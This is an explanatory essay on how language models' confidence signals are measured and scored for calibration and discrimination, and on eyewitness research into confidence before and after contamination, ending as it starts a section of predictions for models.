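# When a language model's own confidence can signal that it is wrong

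## Confidence signals in language models and how they are scored

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer needs some other sign of how far to trust it.

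Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or into a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, using example conversations, people's preferences between pairs of answers, or automatic rewards for correct results. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that the probabilities of base models tend to match how often they are right, and that post-training often disturbs this match.

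A confidence signal is any quantity a model produces that people treat as a sign of how likely its answer is to be correct. Five are in common use, and they differ in what they measure, how much compute they take and who can read them.

### Five signals for one question

One prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) contains the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The right answer is Thomas Jefferson.

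The most direct signal is the answer probability, the probability that the model's own output distribution gives to the tokens of its answer. It is easiest to read in a multiple-choice test. If Jefferson is option B, the researcher looks up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should appear and rescales them to add up to 1. For a free answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. Suppose the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.60 and then "Jefferson" 0.95. The answer "Thomas Jefferson" gets 0.57. But the model might also have written "Jefferson" (say 0.20) or "It was Thomas Jefferson" (say 0.08). All three mean the same, so the probability of naming the right man is 0.85, and the figure for any one wording understates it. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because every extra token multiplies in another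 number below 1. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. For the two-token answer, this turns 0.57 into about 0.75, so the probability reported for an answer also depends on how the researcher computes it.

Outsiders can read this signal only if the company running the model releases the probabilities, and fewer companies now do. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what companies release. OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for at most five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and then only in some configurations. Google stopped releasing them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Even when probabilities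 are available, they can be hard to use. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) covers nine models, two of which exposed probabilities, and between 65% and 94% of those two models' values were above 0.99.

Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They used the probability of the token for "True" as the confidence signal and called it P(True). Because only two continuations matter, different phrasings of a right answer no longer compete for probability. The values were badly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding examples improved them, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own attempts at the question improved them further. P(True) needs the same access to probabilities as the answer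 probability, plus a second run. Some researchers without that access ask the model to state the number in text and still call it P(True). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) does this, although the result is strictly a stated confidence collected after the answer.

Sampling agreement needs no probabilities at all. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with the random choice of tokens switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share that falls in the largest group. In the prompt from Kadavath and colleagues, the five attempts shown to the model were Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. The most common answer is right, with an agreement of 40%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*,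 used a measure that takes in the whole spread of answers. If a share *p* of the answers falls in each meaning group, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

It is 0 when all answers agree, about 1.33 for the five attempts above, and about 1.61 when five answers all differ. They counted two answers as the same if a test found that each implied the other. This test can fail. For example, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted this as disagreement.

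Anyone who can send questions to a model can measure agreement among its repeated answers, but this multiplies the computation needed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question. The score is also coarse, since with three repeats only zero, one, two or three of them can match the original answer. Agreement cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception common in its training text. Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method only at errors that change from one attempt to the next.

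Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers when asked. It is the easiest signal to collect because it requires only one run and the model's text output, so it works on every commercial model. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 stands for a pure guess among four options. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) had models assign a probability to every option and rescaled the probabilities if they did not add up to 1.

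Confidence expressed in words ("it was probably Jefferson") reads more naturally than a number, but someone has to decide what level of confidence "probably" stands for. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 such answers per language conveyed. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers also rated the most confident phrasings lower than the other groups did.

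An internal probe takes the opposite route and ignores the text of the answer. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some quantity, such as likely correctness, from those numbers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

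$$p(\text{correct} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b).$$

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer, taken at the last token. The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on questions whose answers the researcher has already marked right or wrong. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For our question, the researcher would feed in the text, copy out **h** and compute one number. The method requires marked answers and the model itself, including its weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. A probe may also pick up something other than what its maker intended. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven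 tests on factual recall, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as the earliest successful probe. Such a probe may be detecting that certain kinds of question are hard, which is useful but reveals little about what the model has computed about Jefferson.

These five signals do not all measure the same quantity. In the small open models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, raw stated confidence and the probe's output were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.086 (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). A result about "model confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal the researchers used.

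### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a signal is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, not of a single answer. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the values, so they can be on any scale.

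Two imaginary models show how far these can come apart. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

If a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence each and gets 70 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores don't help identify the 30 errors, because every answer has the same score.

Model B assigns 99% confidence to each of its right answers and 90% to each of its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, because its average confidence is 96%, far above its accuracy. But someone who knows this pattern can flag every answer below 95% confidence and catch every error with no false alarms.

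Researchers have one measure for each property and a third that combines the two. All three require a confidence value *p* between 0 and 1 for each answer, and a mark *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the *N* answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers *n* in each bin:

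$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| .$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. Model A has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B has 30 answers with a gap of 0.90 and 70 with a gap of 0.01, so its ECE is 0.277. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size give the same ECE. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy. Across the eleven models they tested, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points on average.

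The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simple meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win. With *R* right and *W* wrong answers,

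$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{R\,W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr),$$

where **1**[…] counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three right answers carry 95%, 90% and 80%, and two wrong ones carry 90% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs, four put the right answer first, one is a tie and one is the wrong way round, so AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Model B wins every bet and scores 1. Model A ties every bet and scores 0.5, which is what coin-flipping would achieve.

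*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out the half credit for ties, but some papers, including *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), print the formula without it. Taken literally, that version gives Model A a score of 0, as if its confidence were perfectly backwards. Ties are also common in real data, because models often state their confidence as one of a few round numbers.

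The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the reporter's true one. The reason takes one line of algebra. If an answer is right with probability *q* and the report is *p*, the expected score is

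$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and the reported confidence does not affect the second. The second term also gives a baseline for guessing. Someone who picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare models with this figure.

One might expect the Brier score to favour Model B, since it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. It does not. Model A scores 0.210 and Model B 0.243. To see why, split the score into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973:

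$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, and is high when the signal separates right answers from wrong ones well. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers and is 0.21 for both models. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution. Model B has the maximum possible resolution, 0.21, but its reliability term is 0.243 because its confidence values don't match its accuracy. A single Brier score can therefore obscure the fact that a poorly calibrated signal sorts right and wrong answers perfectly.

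### Why ECE depends on the grouping

Calculating expected calibration error (ECE) exactly would require the accuracy at each level of confidence. But a test of a few hundred questions may contain only one answer at 83%, so the measured accuracy at that level would be either 0% or 100%. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence, and the width of the range they choose can raise or lower the measured ECE.

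Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 72% confidence, of which 60% are right, and 50 at 78%, of which 90% are right. In a single bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 75% gives a gap of 12 percentage points in each half, so ECE is 0.12 for the same answers.

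Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance has more effect on the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. A bin with five answers at 70% confidence can contain three or four correct answers but not 3.5, so the gap is at least ten percentage points even if the signal is perfect. Hsiao had this problem with tasks of 300 examples each, where sufficiently fine bins would have held five or six answers, and used the Brier score for those tasks instead.

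ECE even depends on which bin a boundary value goes in. If 90% goes in the same bin as 99%, Model B's ECE drops from 0.277 to 0.263, and the bin's average hides the model's separation of right answers from wrong ones. There is no standard way to bin answers. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given exactly 100%. Others smooth the data instead of binning it. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

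### The same split in real data

Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated three confidence signals against answers they had already graded. They then compared the signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
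| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three signals, and sampling agreement has the worst. The order is reversed for resolution, where agreement sorts answers about twice as well as stated confidence does. Stated confidence gets its low calibration error much as Model A does, by staying close to the overall share of right answers. ECE also depends on the number of bins. The probe looks as well calibrated as stated confidence with ten bins but clearly worse with 15.

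I would not use this table to rank the signals, because the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement between samples did in two commercial models, but they drew only three extra samples per question, and each model made fewer than ten errors.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because confidence values are often on the wrong scale but can still rank answers well.

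The case for ranking is that, given enough marked answers, anyone can repair Model B by relabelling 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong". No relabelling can repair Model A, because its output does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But Model B's repair may not hold for new questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a probe trained on trivia that still ranked answers usefully on a set of mathematics problems, although its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right. And someone new to Model B who sees a single answer marked 90% will reasonably believe it.

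A signal can warn of error or be well calibrated, and it can have either property without the other. Evaluating each of the five signals therefore means checking both whether it is lower for wrong answers and whether its values match how often the answers are correct. Training or feedback might damage one property without affecting the other.

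## What eyewitness research found about confidence before and after contamination

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people since the 1970s. A witness picks someone out of a police lineup and says how sure she is. The jury usually can't check her answer, so it relies on her confidence. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed this research and concluded that how informative her confidence is depends on when and how someone asks for it. It is informative when she first reports it, if nobody has influenced her, but no longer at trial, after months of conversations with police and lawyers.

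By 2016, DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to over 70% of them. In every such case that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the witness was highly confident in court. Many courts concluded that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court told trial judges to stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty. But Garrett found that most of these witnesses had been unsure when they first identified the suspect.

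### Jennifer Thompson and Ronald Cotton

Ronald Cotton stood trial for rape in 1985. The victim, Jennifer Thompson, told the court without hesitation that he was her attacker. Her testimony was the main evidence against him, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA testing cleared him.

When police first showed Thompson photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before she said, "I think this is the guy." Everyone in the photographs was a suspect, so any choice would have pointed to a possible defendant. Police later put Cotton in a live lineup as the only suspect. The real rapist, Bobby Poole, was in neither lineup. Officers told Thompson things that seemed to confirm her choice, and she became more certain. In 2000 she wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs. She was sincere, but her memory of her own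 confidence had changed. Wixted and Wells blame the legal system for relying on her later answer when it had her hesitant first one.

### The five conditions

A proper lineup places one suspect among several "fillers", people who resemble the suspect and whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells call an identification procedure "pristine" if it meets five conditions from a 1998 white paper by psychologists. Confidence collected this way is uncontaminated, because little except the witness's memory could have affected it.

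1. **The lineup contains only one suspect.** With five fillers, a witness who guesses will pick a filler five times out of six, and the police will know that she is wrong. Wixted and Wells compare a lineup made up entirely of suspects to a multiple-choice test in which every answer counts as right.

2. **The suspect does not stand out.** If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, the fillers offer no protection. Researchers check for this by giving the description to people who never saw the crime. In a fair six-person lineup, these "mock witnesses" should pick the suspect about one time in six. Sometimes a match with the verbal description is not enough. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help, and he spent 29 years in prison for an assault by a man who closely resembled him. In such a case the fillers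 need to look like the sketch too.

3. **The officer warns the witness that the offender may be absent.** Witnesses tend to assume that their job is to find him. In every mistaken identification that DNA testing later exposed, the right answer was "none of these". An officer can undo the warning beforehand with a remark such as "we got the guy". Quinlivan and colleagues found that hints of this kind largely cancelled the warning, and made witnesses both more likely to pick an innocent person and more confident when they did.

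4. **The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.** Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) had volunteers run lineups from a script and led some of them to expect the offender in a particular position. He was never there. Witnesses who chose the expected person were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator expected nobody in particular. All of the administrators believed that they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed that they had received none.

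5. **The officer records the witness's confidence immediately.** She should give it before she can learn whether she picked the suspect. This depends on the fourth condition, since an officer who knows the answer can reveal it by a nod or a change of tone.

### Why early studies saw almost no link

In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup, which contains the culprit for half of them. They pick someone or reject the lineup, then rate their confidence. Early researchers scored each decision 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated these scores with confidence. The correlation was usually between 0 and 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

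One problem was that the early studies pooled witnesses who picked someone with witnesses who rejected the lineup. Confidence is a much weaker guide to accuracy in people who reject a lineup, and those people do not testify against anyone. In a 1995 review of 30 experiments, Sporer and colleagues found that the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.41 when they looked only at witnesses who picked someone. Later authors often cited that review as evidence that the link was weak.

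The correlation itself also misled people. Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that it can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose that 50 witnesses report 60% confidence and 30 of them are right, while another 50 report 80% and 40 of them are right. Confidence matches accuracy exactly. For perfectly calibrated reports, the correlation is the standard deviation of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 accuracy scores:

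$$r = \frac{\text{SD}(\text{confidence})}{\sqrt{\bar{a}\,(1-\bar{a})}} = \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.22,$$

where *ā* is overall accuracy. If the two groups had instead reported 40% and 100%, and again been right exactly that often, overall accuracy would still be 70% but the correlation would be 0.65. The statistic depends heavily on how widely the reports are spread.

A correlation of 0.22 does indicate that confidence is a poor way to sort right identifications from wrong ones. For the witnesses at 60% and 80%, its AUROC is only 0.62. But a jury has one witness with one level of confidence, and it needs to know how often witnesses that confident are right, which the correlation doesn't measure.

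### From calibration curves to suspect-only accuracy

A calibration curve shows how accuracy changes with confidence more directly than a correlation does. Researchers take the witnesses who picked someone, group them by confidence, and plot the share of each group that picked the culprit. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells (2006), which Wixted and Wells use as their example, witnesses who reported 0% to 20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those who reported 90% to 100% were right 84.9% of the time. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment were only 0.32 when the target was a thief and 0.36 when the target was a waiter.

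The most confident witnesses in that experiment still look overconfident. But the curve counts every choice of a filler as an error, and those errors do not lead to charges, because the police already know that the filler is innocent. A court only needs to know how often an identified suspect is guilty. In 2015 the psychologist Laura Mickes introduced a curve that leaves the fillers out. At each level of confidence *c*,

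$$\text{suspect-only accuracy}_c = \frac{G_c}{G_c + I_c},$$

where *G* is the number of identifications of guilty suspects and *I* the number of identifications of innocent ones. Most experiments have no designated innocent suspect. Researchers then estimate *I* by taking all the choices from lineups without the culprit and dividing by the number of people in the lineup.

Suppose that, in an experiment with eight-person lineups, 80 highly confident witnesses pick the culprit and another 80 pick someone from a lineup without him. The calibration curve counts all 160 picks, so their accuracy is 50%. Suspect-only accuracy leaves out picks of fillers, the lineup members who are not suspects. An estimated 80 ÷ 8 = 10 of the wrong picks landed on the innocent suspect, so suspect-only accuracy is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

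When half the lineups contain the culprit, random choices produce a suspect-only accuracy of 50%, so a score of 60% is close to guessing. The division by lineup size assumes a perfectly fair lineup. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) report in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* that Fitzgerald and colleagues found this assumption makes highly confident witnesses look more accurate than they are.

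Wixted and Wells obtained the original data for three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 review, which had an average correlation of 0.37, slightly below the figure that had helped to persuade courts to ignore confidence. Suspect-only accuracy in the three averaged 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest. They then combined 15 later experiments that used a confidence scale from 0 to 100 and lineups designed to be fair. Accuracy was 63.7% for witnesses at 0% to 20% confidence and 97.1% for witnesses at 90% to 100%. High-confidence accuracy varied little between experiments, from 94.2% to 99.7%, while low-confidence accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%. When they included identifications of fillers, calibration was almost perfect on average.

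### Real witnesses in Houston

Volunteers in an experiment know that their choices won't send anyone to prison, so Wixted, Mickes and colleagues studied real witnesses, working with the robbery division of the Houston Police Department in 2013. They analysed 348 six-person photo lineups. In each, the suspect was a stranger to the witness, and the officer running the lineup did not know which person was the suspect. In a sample of 30 lineups, mock witnesses who had only the description picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

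In a real case nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty, but a witness who picks a filler is known to be wrong. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair lineup with five fillers, a mistaken witness is five times as likely to pick a filler as to pick an innocent suspect, so about three of the 72 suspects picked were probably innocent. That leaves 69 correct identifications, or 96%. A statistical model put the accuracy of suspect identifications at about 97% for high confidence and close to 50% for low confidence.

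Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, checked the Houston figures against a new experiment by Ayala and colleagues, which used a similar procedure with 6,230 participants. The researchers knew who was guilty in the experiment, so they could count the errors directly. High-confidence accuracy was again about 97%. This agreement supports the Houston estimate, although that estimate still depends on the lineups having been fair.

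### How contamination breaks the link

Wixted and Wells explain the link between confidence and accuracy with signal detection theory, a standard model of recognition. Each face in the lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree, and the culprit's face usually matches better than an innocent person's. The witness picks a face if its match passes a threshold, and she reports higher confidence if it passes a higher one. In their illustration, 37% of culprits' faces pass the highest threshold, but only 2% of innocent people's faces do. With equal numbers of each, 95% of high-confidence identifications are right. In the low-confidence range, the shares are 13% of culprits' faces and 9% of innocent people's, so only 59% of those identifications are right.

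This works as long as the strength of the match is the witness's only evidence. If an officer then says, "Good, you identified the suspect," she has a second reason to feel sure, unrelated to her memory. A 2014 meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass found that such comments raise confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation, and in correct ones by less.

That difference matters because an equal rise for everyone would not change the order of the reports. Suppose confidence is normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 60% for correct witnesses, 40% for mistaken ones, and a standard deviation of 20 points for both. The AUROC is then 0.76. If everyone's confidence rose by 20 points, calibration would change but the AUROC would not. If mistaken witnesses rose by 20 points and correct ones by only 10, the AUROC would drop to 0.64. Confirming feedback can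 therefore worsen discrimination as well as calibration.

Feedback also changes what witnesses remember. In these experiments, researchers ask witnesses how confident they were *at the time of the identification*, before the comment. Witnesses who heard a confirming comment recall having been more confident than they were. They also report having had a better view of the offender and having paid more attention. Most say the comment did not influence them, but Wells and Bradfield (1998) found that these witnesses were affected as much as those who said it did. A court therefore needs a record of the witness's confidence from the time of the identification, because asking about it later can't recover it. Wixted and Wells recommend video for this reason.

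Witnesses seem to treat praise as a sign that they picked the suspect. Dysart, Lawson and Rainey (2012) found that telling mistaken witnesses they had been "a really great witness" raised their confidence, but not if they knew that the officer had no idea who the suspect was.

Confidence can also rise without any comment. A witness may see the same suspect in a lineup, at a hearing and again at trial, and his face becomes more familiar each time. If she mistakes that familiarity for a memory of the crime, she can identify an innocent man with high confidence. Preparing for cross-examination can also raise confidence, presumably because rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid, even if it is false.

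### Unfair lineups

An unfair lineup can mislead a witness before she gives her first answer. If only the suspect fits her description, he will seem a strong match compared with the others in the lineup, whether or not he is guilty. She is then more likely to pick him and may be more confident when she does.

Wetmore and colleagues (2015) compared fair lineups with lineups biased against an innocent suspect. At the highest of seven confidence levels, suspect-only accuracy was 100% in the fair lineups and 80% in the biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) used an offender with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 66% when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, and about 86% when everyone had it or the researchers covered it on every face.

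That second figure is a problem for Wixted and Wells because accuracy was well below the usual 95% or more even though the lineups were fair. They had no obvious explanation and took the result as a reminder that researchers do not fully understand what makes confident witnesses accurate.

### What low and high confidence can show

Wixted and Wells therefore treat low confidence in a first identification as a warning under any procedure. A hesitant identification is unreliable even when the lineup is good, and more so when it is bad. They treat high confidence as strong evidence only if the procedure was good, because otherwise it may have come from the lineup or the officer.

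This makes sense because nearly all the influences they describe raise confidence. A witness who remains unsure despite an unfair lineup or an encouraging officer probably has a weak memory of the suspect. The argument would not hold for an influence that made correct witnesses doubt themselves.

A witness can still be right despite a warning of this kind. In the 15 experiments, even the least confident witnesses identified the guilty suspect more often than chance would predict. High confidence also keeps some value under poor procedures. According to Wixted and Mickes, confidence still predicts accuracy in a "showup", where police present only the suspect, but highly confident witnesses are right only about 80% of the time. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) went further in their comment, *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's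 *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they argued that a jury may learn more from how confident the witness was than from whether the procedure met every condition.

### The dispute over applying these findings

Other researchers worry about what courts will do with a figure like 97%. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer wrote in 2019 about the pitfalls of using confidence to judge an individual identification, and Berkowitz, Garrett, Fenn and Loftus warned in 2022 against relying too much on confidence. Jurors have to decide about one witness, and an average over many witnesses may not hold for that one.

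Wixted and Mickes reply that they never meant "confidence trumps all". They want courts to consider each case separately and to look at other evidence, such as how quickly the witness decided and what words she used. This is more cautious than the 2017 review, in which Wixted and Wells wanted low initial confidence to overshadow all other considerations.

**Unknown base rates.** Most experiments put the culprit in half of the lineups, but police lineups may contain a guilty suspect much less often. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If suspect-only accuracy is *a* when half the suspects are guilty, and the true share of guilty suspects is *b*, then

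$$\text{odds of guilt} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Applying this to the averages from the 15 experiments gives:

| Share of lineups with a guilty suspect | Accuracy at low confidence | Accuracy at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 97% |
| 35% | 49% | 95% |
| 10% | 16% | 79% |

If police put people in lineups on little more than a hunch, even a highly confident witness will often be wrong. Wixted and Wells want police to require some evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. In a survey they cite, more than a third of American investigators thought they didn't need any evidence to do so.

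The only estimate for a real police force comes from Houston, where the statistical model estimated that 35% of suspects were guilty. To test the model, Wixted and Mickes applied it to the experiment by Ayala and colleagues after hiding which lineups contained the culprit. It estimated 45% where the true share was 50%, and 60% where the true share was 61%. The model seems to work on fair lineups, but an estimate from one city is weak evidence about others.

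Plea bargains can change the proportion of innocent suspects again before a trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence identifications, of which 98% are correct. All 200 innocent suspects go to trial, but 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, leaving only 294 to be tried. About 40% of the defendants at trial are then innocent, although the witnesses were wrong only 2% of the time.

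Wixted and Wells suggested that a long delay before the lineup, a short look at the offender or the presence of a weapon might barely affect the accuracy of highly confident witnesses, because people with a weak memory lower their confidence. They noted that distance might be an exception. They estimated that high-confidence accuracy fell to about 70% at the longest distances in a 2014 experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, which tested recognition without lineups. The evidence since then is mixed. Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers a culprit from a simulated distance of 20 metres and found that high-confidence accuracy was 63%. Wixted and Mickes point out that this figure rests on 19 identifications from 1,194 people, so a few careless participants could have changed it a lot.

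The experiment by Ayala and colleagues shows the same pattern in a milder form. At 10 feet, 33% of participants identified a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and 89% of those identifications were correct. Most people adjusted their confidence to how well they had been able to see, although not perfectly.

Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) reanalysed the Houston cases. Witnesses who had a good view picked the suspect in 87% of their high-confidence choices and a filler in the rest. With a poor view, they picked the suspect in only 71%. Wixted and Mickes found almost the same drop, from 88% to 73%, between shorter and longer distances in the data from Ayala and colleagues. When filler choices were excluded, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%. Their reply shows that when lineups are fair, witnesses can confidently pick many fillers but few innocent suspects.

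Moore and colleagues tested 842 children and 213 adults, who watched a theft through a virtual reality headset. Participants saw the thieves for either 6 or 34 seconds and remembered their faces poorly in both versions. Among children who gave the highest confidence, suspect-only accuracy was about 56%, barely better than chance. Adults picked someone with the highest confidence in only eight of 426 lineups, and none of those eight picks was a thief.

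The result for children does not contradict the 2017 review, which made its claim only about adults. Eight choices by adults are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that confident adults stay accurate however weak their memory is. Wixted and Mickes can fairly say that confident errors are rare in such conditions, because confident answers are rare. But that does little to help a jury assess a witness who is confident.

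A lineup that looks fair to mock witnesses can still be biased, for example if the witness has seen the suspect's photograph on social media or if the police chose him because he resembled a published picture. Wixted and Mickes tested for this by fitting a version of their model to the Houston data in which innocent suspects could resemble the offender more than the fillers did. The fit did not improve, and the estimated share of guilty suspects stayed at 35%. This makes a large overall bias less likely but does not rule out bias in a particular lineup.

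Several people on different sides of this dispute agree that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. Wixted and Wells gave that advice in 2021 with Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett, two of the four people who later warned against over-reliance on confidence. The first test shows the witness the suspect's face, so if she recognises him at a second test, she may be remembering him from the first.

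## Predictions for language models, and where the comparison with witnesses fails

A witness's confidence is most useful when she reports it early, before anyone has influenced her. If language models behave similarly, the research on witnesses suggests where to look for failures in their confidence signals. But the same pattern could have different causes in witnesses and models. The comparison helps organize hypotheses, but evidence for them has to come from experiments on models.

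Other researchers have compared models' confidence with people's. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that sampling agreement resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel surer when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Michael and colleagues describe models as "like people, too sure they are right". *InterrogateLLM* (2024), which presents a method for detecting invented answers, cites eyewitness research on whether consistent witnesses are accurate, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) cites research on how witnesses put confidence into words.

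*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of human memory in which a model copies some words, makes up others, and later has to identify which were its own. A model that confuses the two makes a mistake similar to that of a witness who recognizes a face from a police photograph but thinks they remember it from the crime. In one condition, telling Llama 3.3 after each answer whether it was right made it more accurate, but its confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones (AUROC 0.34, where 0.5 is chance).

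### Five predictions and what would refute them

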